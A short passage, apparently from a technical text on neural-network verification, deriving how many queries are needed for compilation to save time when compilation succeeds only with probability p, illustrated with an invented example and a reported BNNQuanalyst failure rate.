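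The rule holds only when compilation succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt also takes C seconds, the user needs more than C/(p(s − d)) queries for compilation to save time on average. With a success rate of one half, the invented example needs 721 queries instead of 361. BNNQuanalyst failed on eight of ten images for one of its largest networks at five flipped pixels, and that failure rate would make the threshold five times as high as under the simple rule.
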